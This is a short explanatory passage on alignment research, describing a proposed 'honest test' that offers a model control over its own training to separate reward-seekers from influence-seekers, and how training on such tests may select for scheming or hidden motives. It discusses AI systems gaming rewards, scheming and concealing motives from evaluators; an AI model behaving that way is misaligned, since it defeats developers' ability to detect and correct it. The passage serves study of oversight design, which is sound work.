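An influence-seeker can be told apart from a reward-seeker only when reward and deployment conflict. Redwood Research describes a possible check, called an honest test, in which developers truthfully offer a model full control over its own training inside a sealed-off system. A reward-seeker should accept and give itself the maximum reward, even if the developers then decide not to deploy it, while an influence-seeker should decline. The test works only if the model believes the offer, which may be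 difficult to arrange. *A Toy Environment For Exploring Reasoning About Reward* reports that almost any question touching on reward led the model it studied to speculate at length about what the developers wanted it to think they wanted. Such reasoning could support nearly any interpretation of the model's motives.

How developers respond to the results also affects which motives are selected. If they train against every model that takes the offer, they weaken open reward-seeking, but they reinforce any motive that leads a model to decline. That motive could be a real wish to behave well, but it could also be influence-seeking, scheming, or a reward-seeker's new belief that such offers are never honest. Redwood Research therefore recommends keeping some good tests out of training. A developer who does so may keep finding misalignment without having a way to remove it, and may then be tempted,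 under pressure from competitors, to train on those tests.
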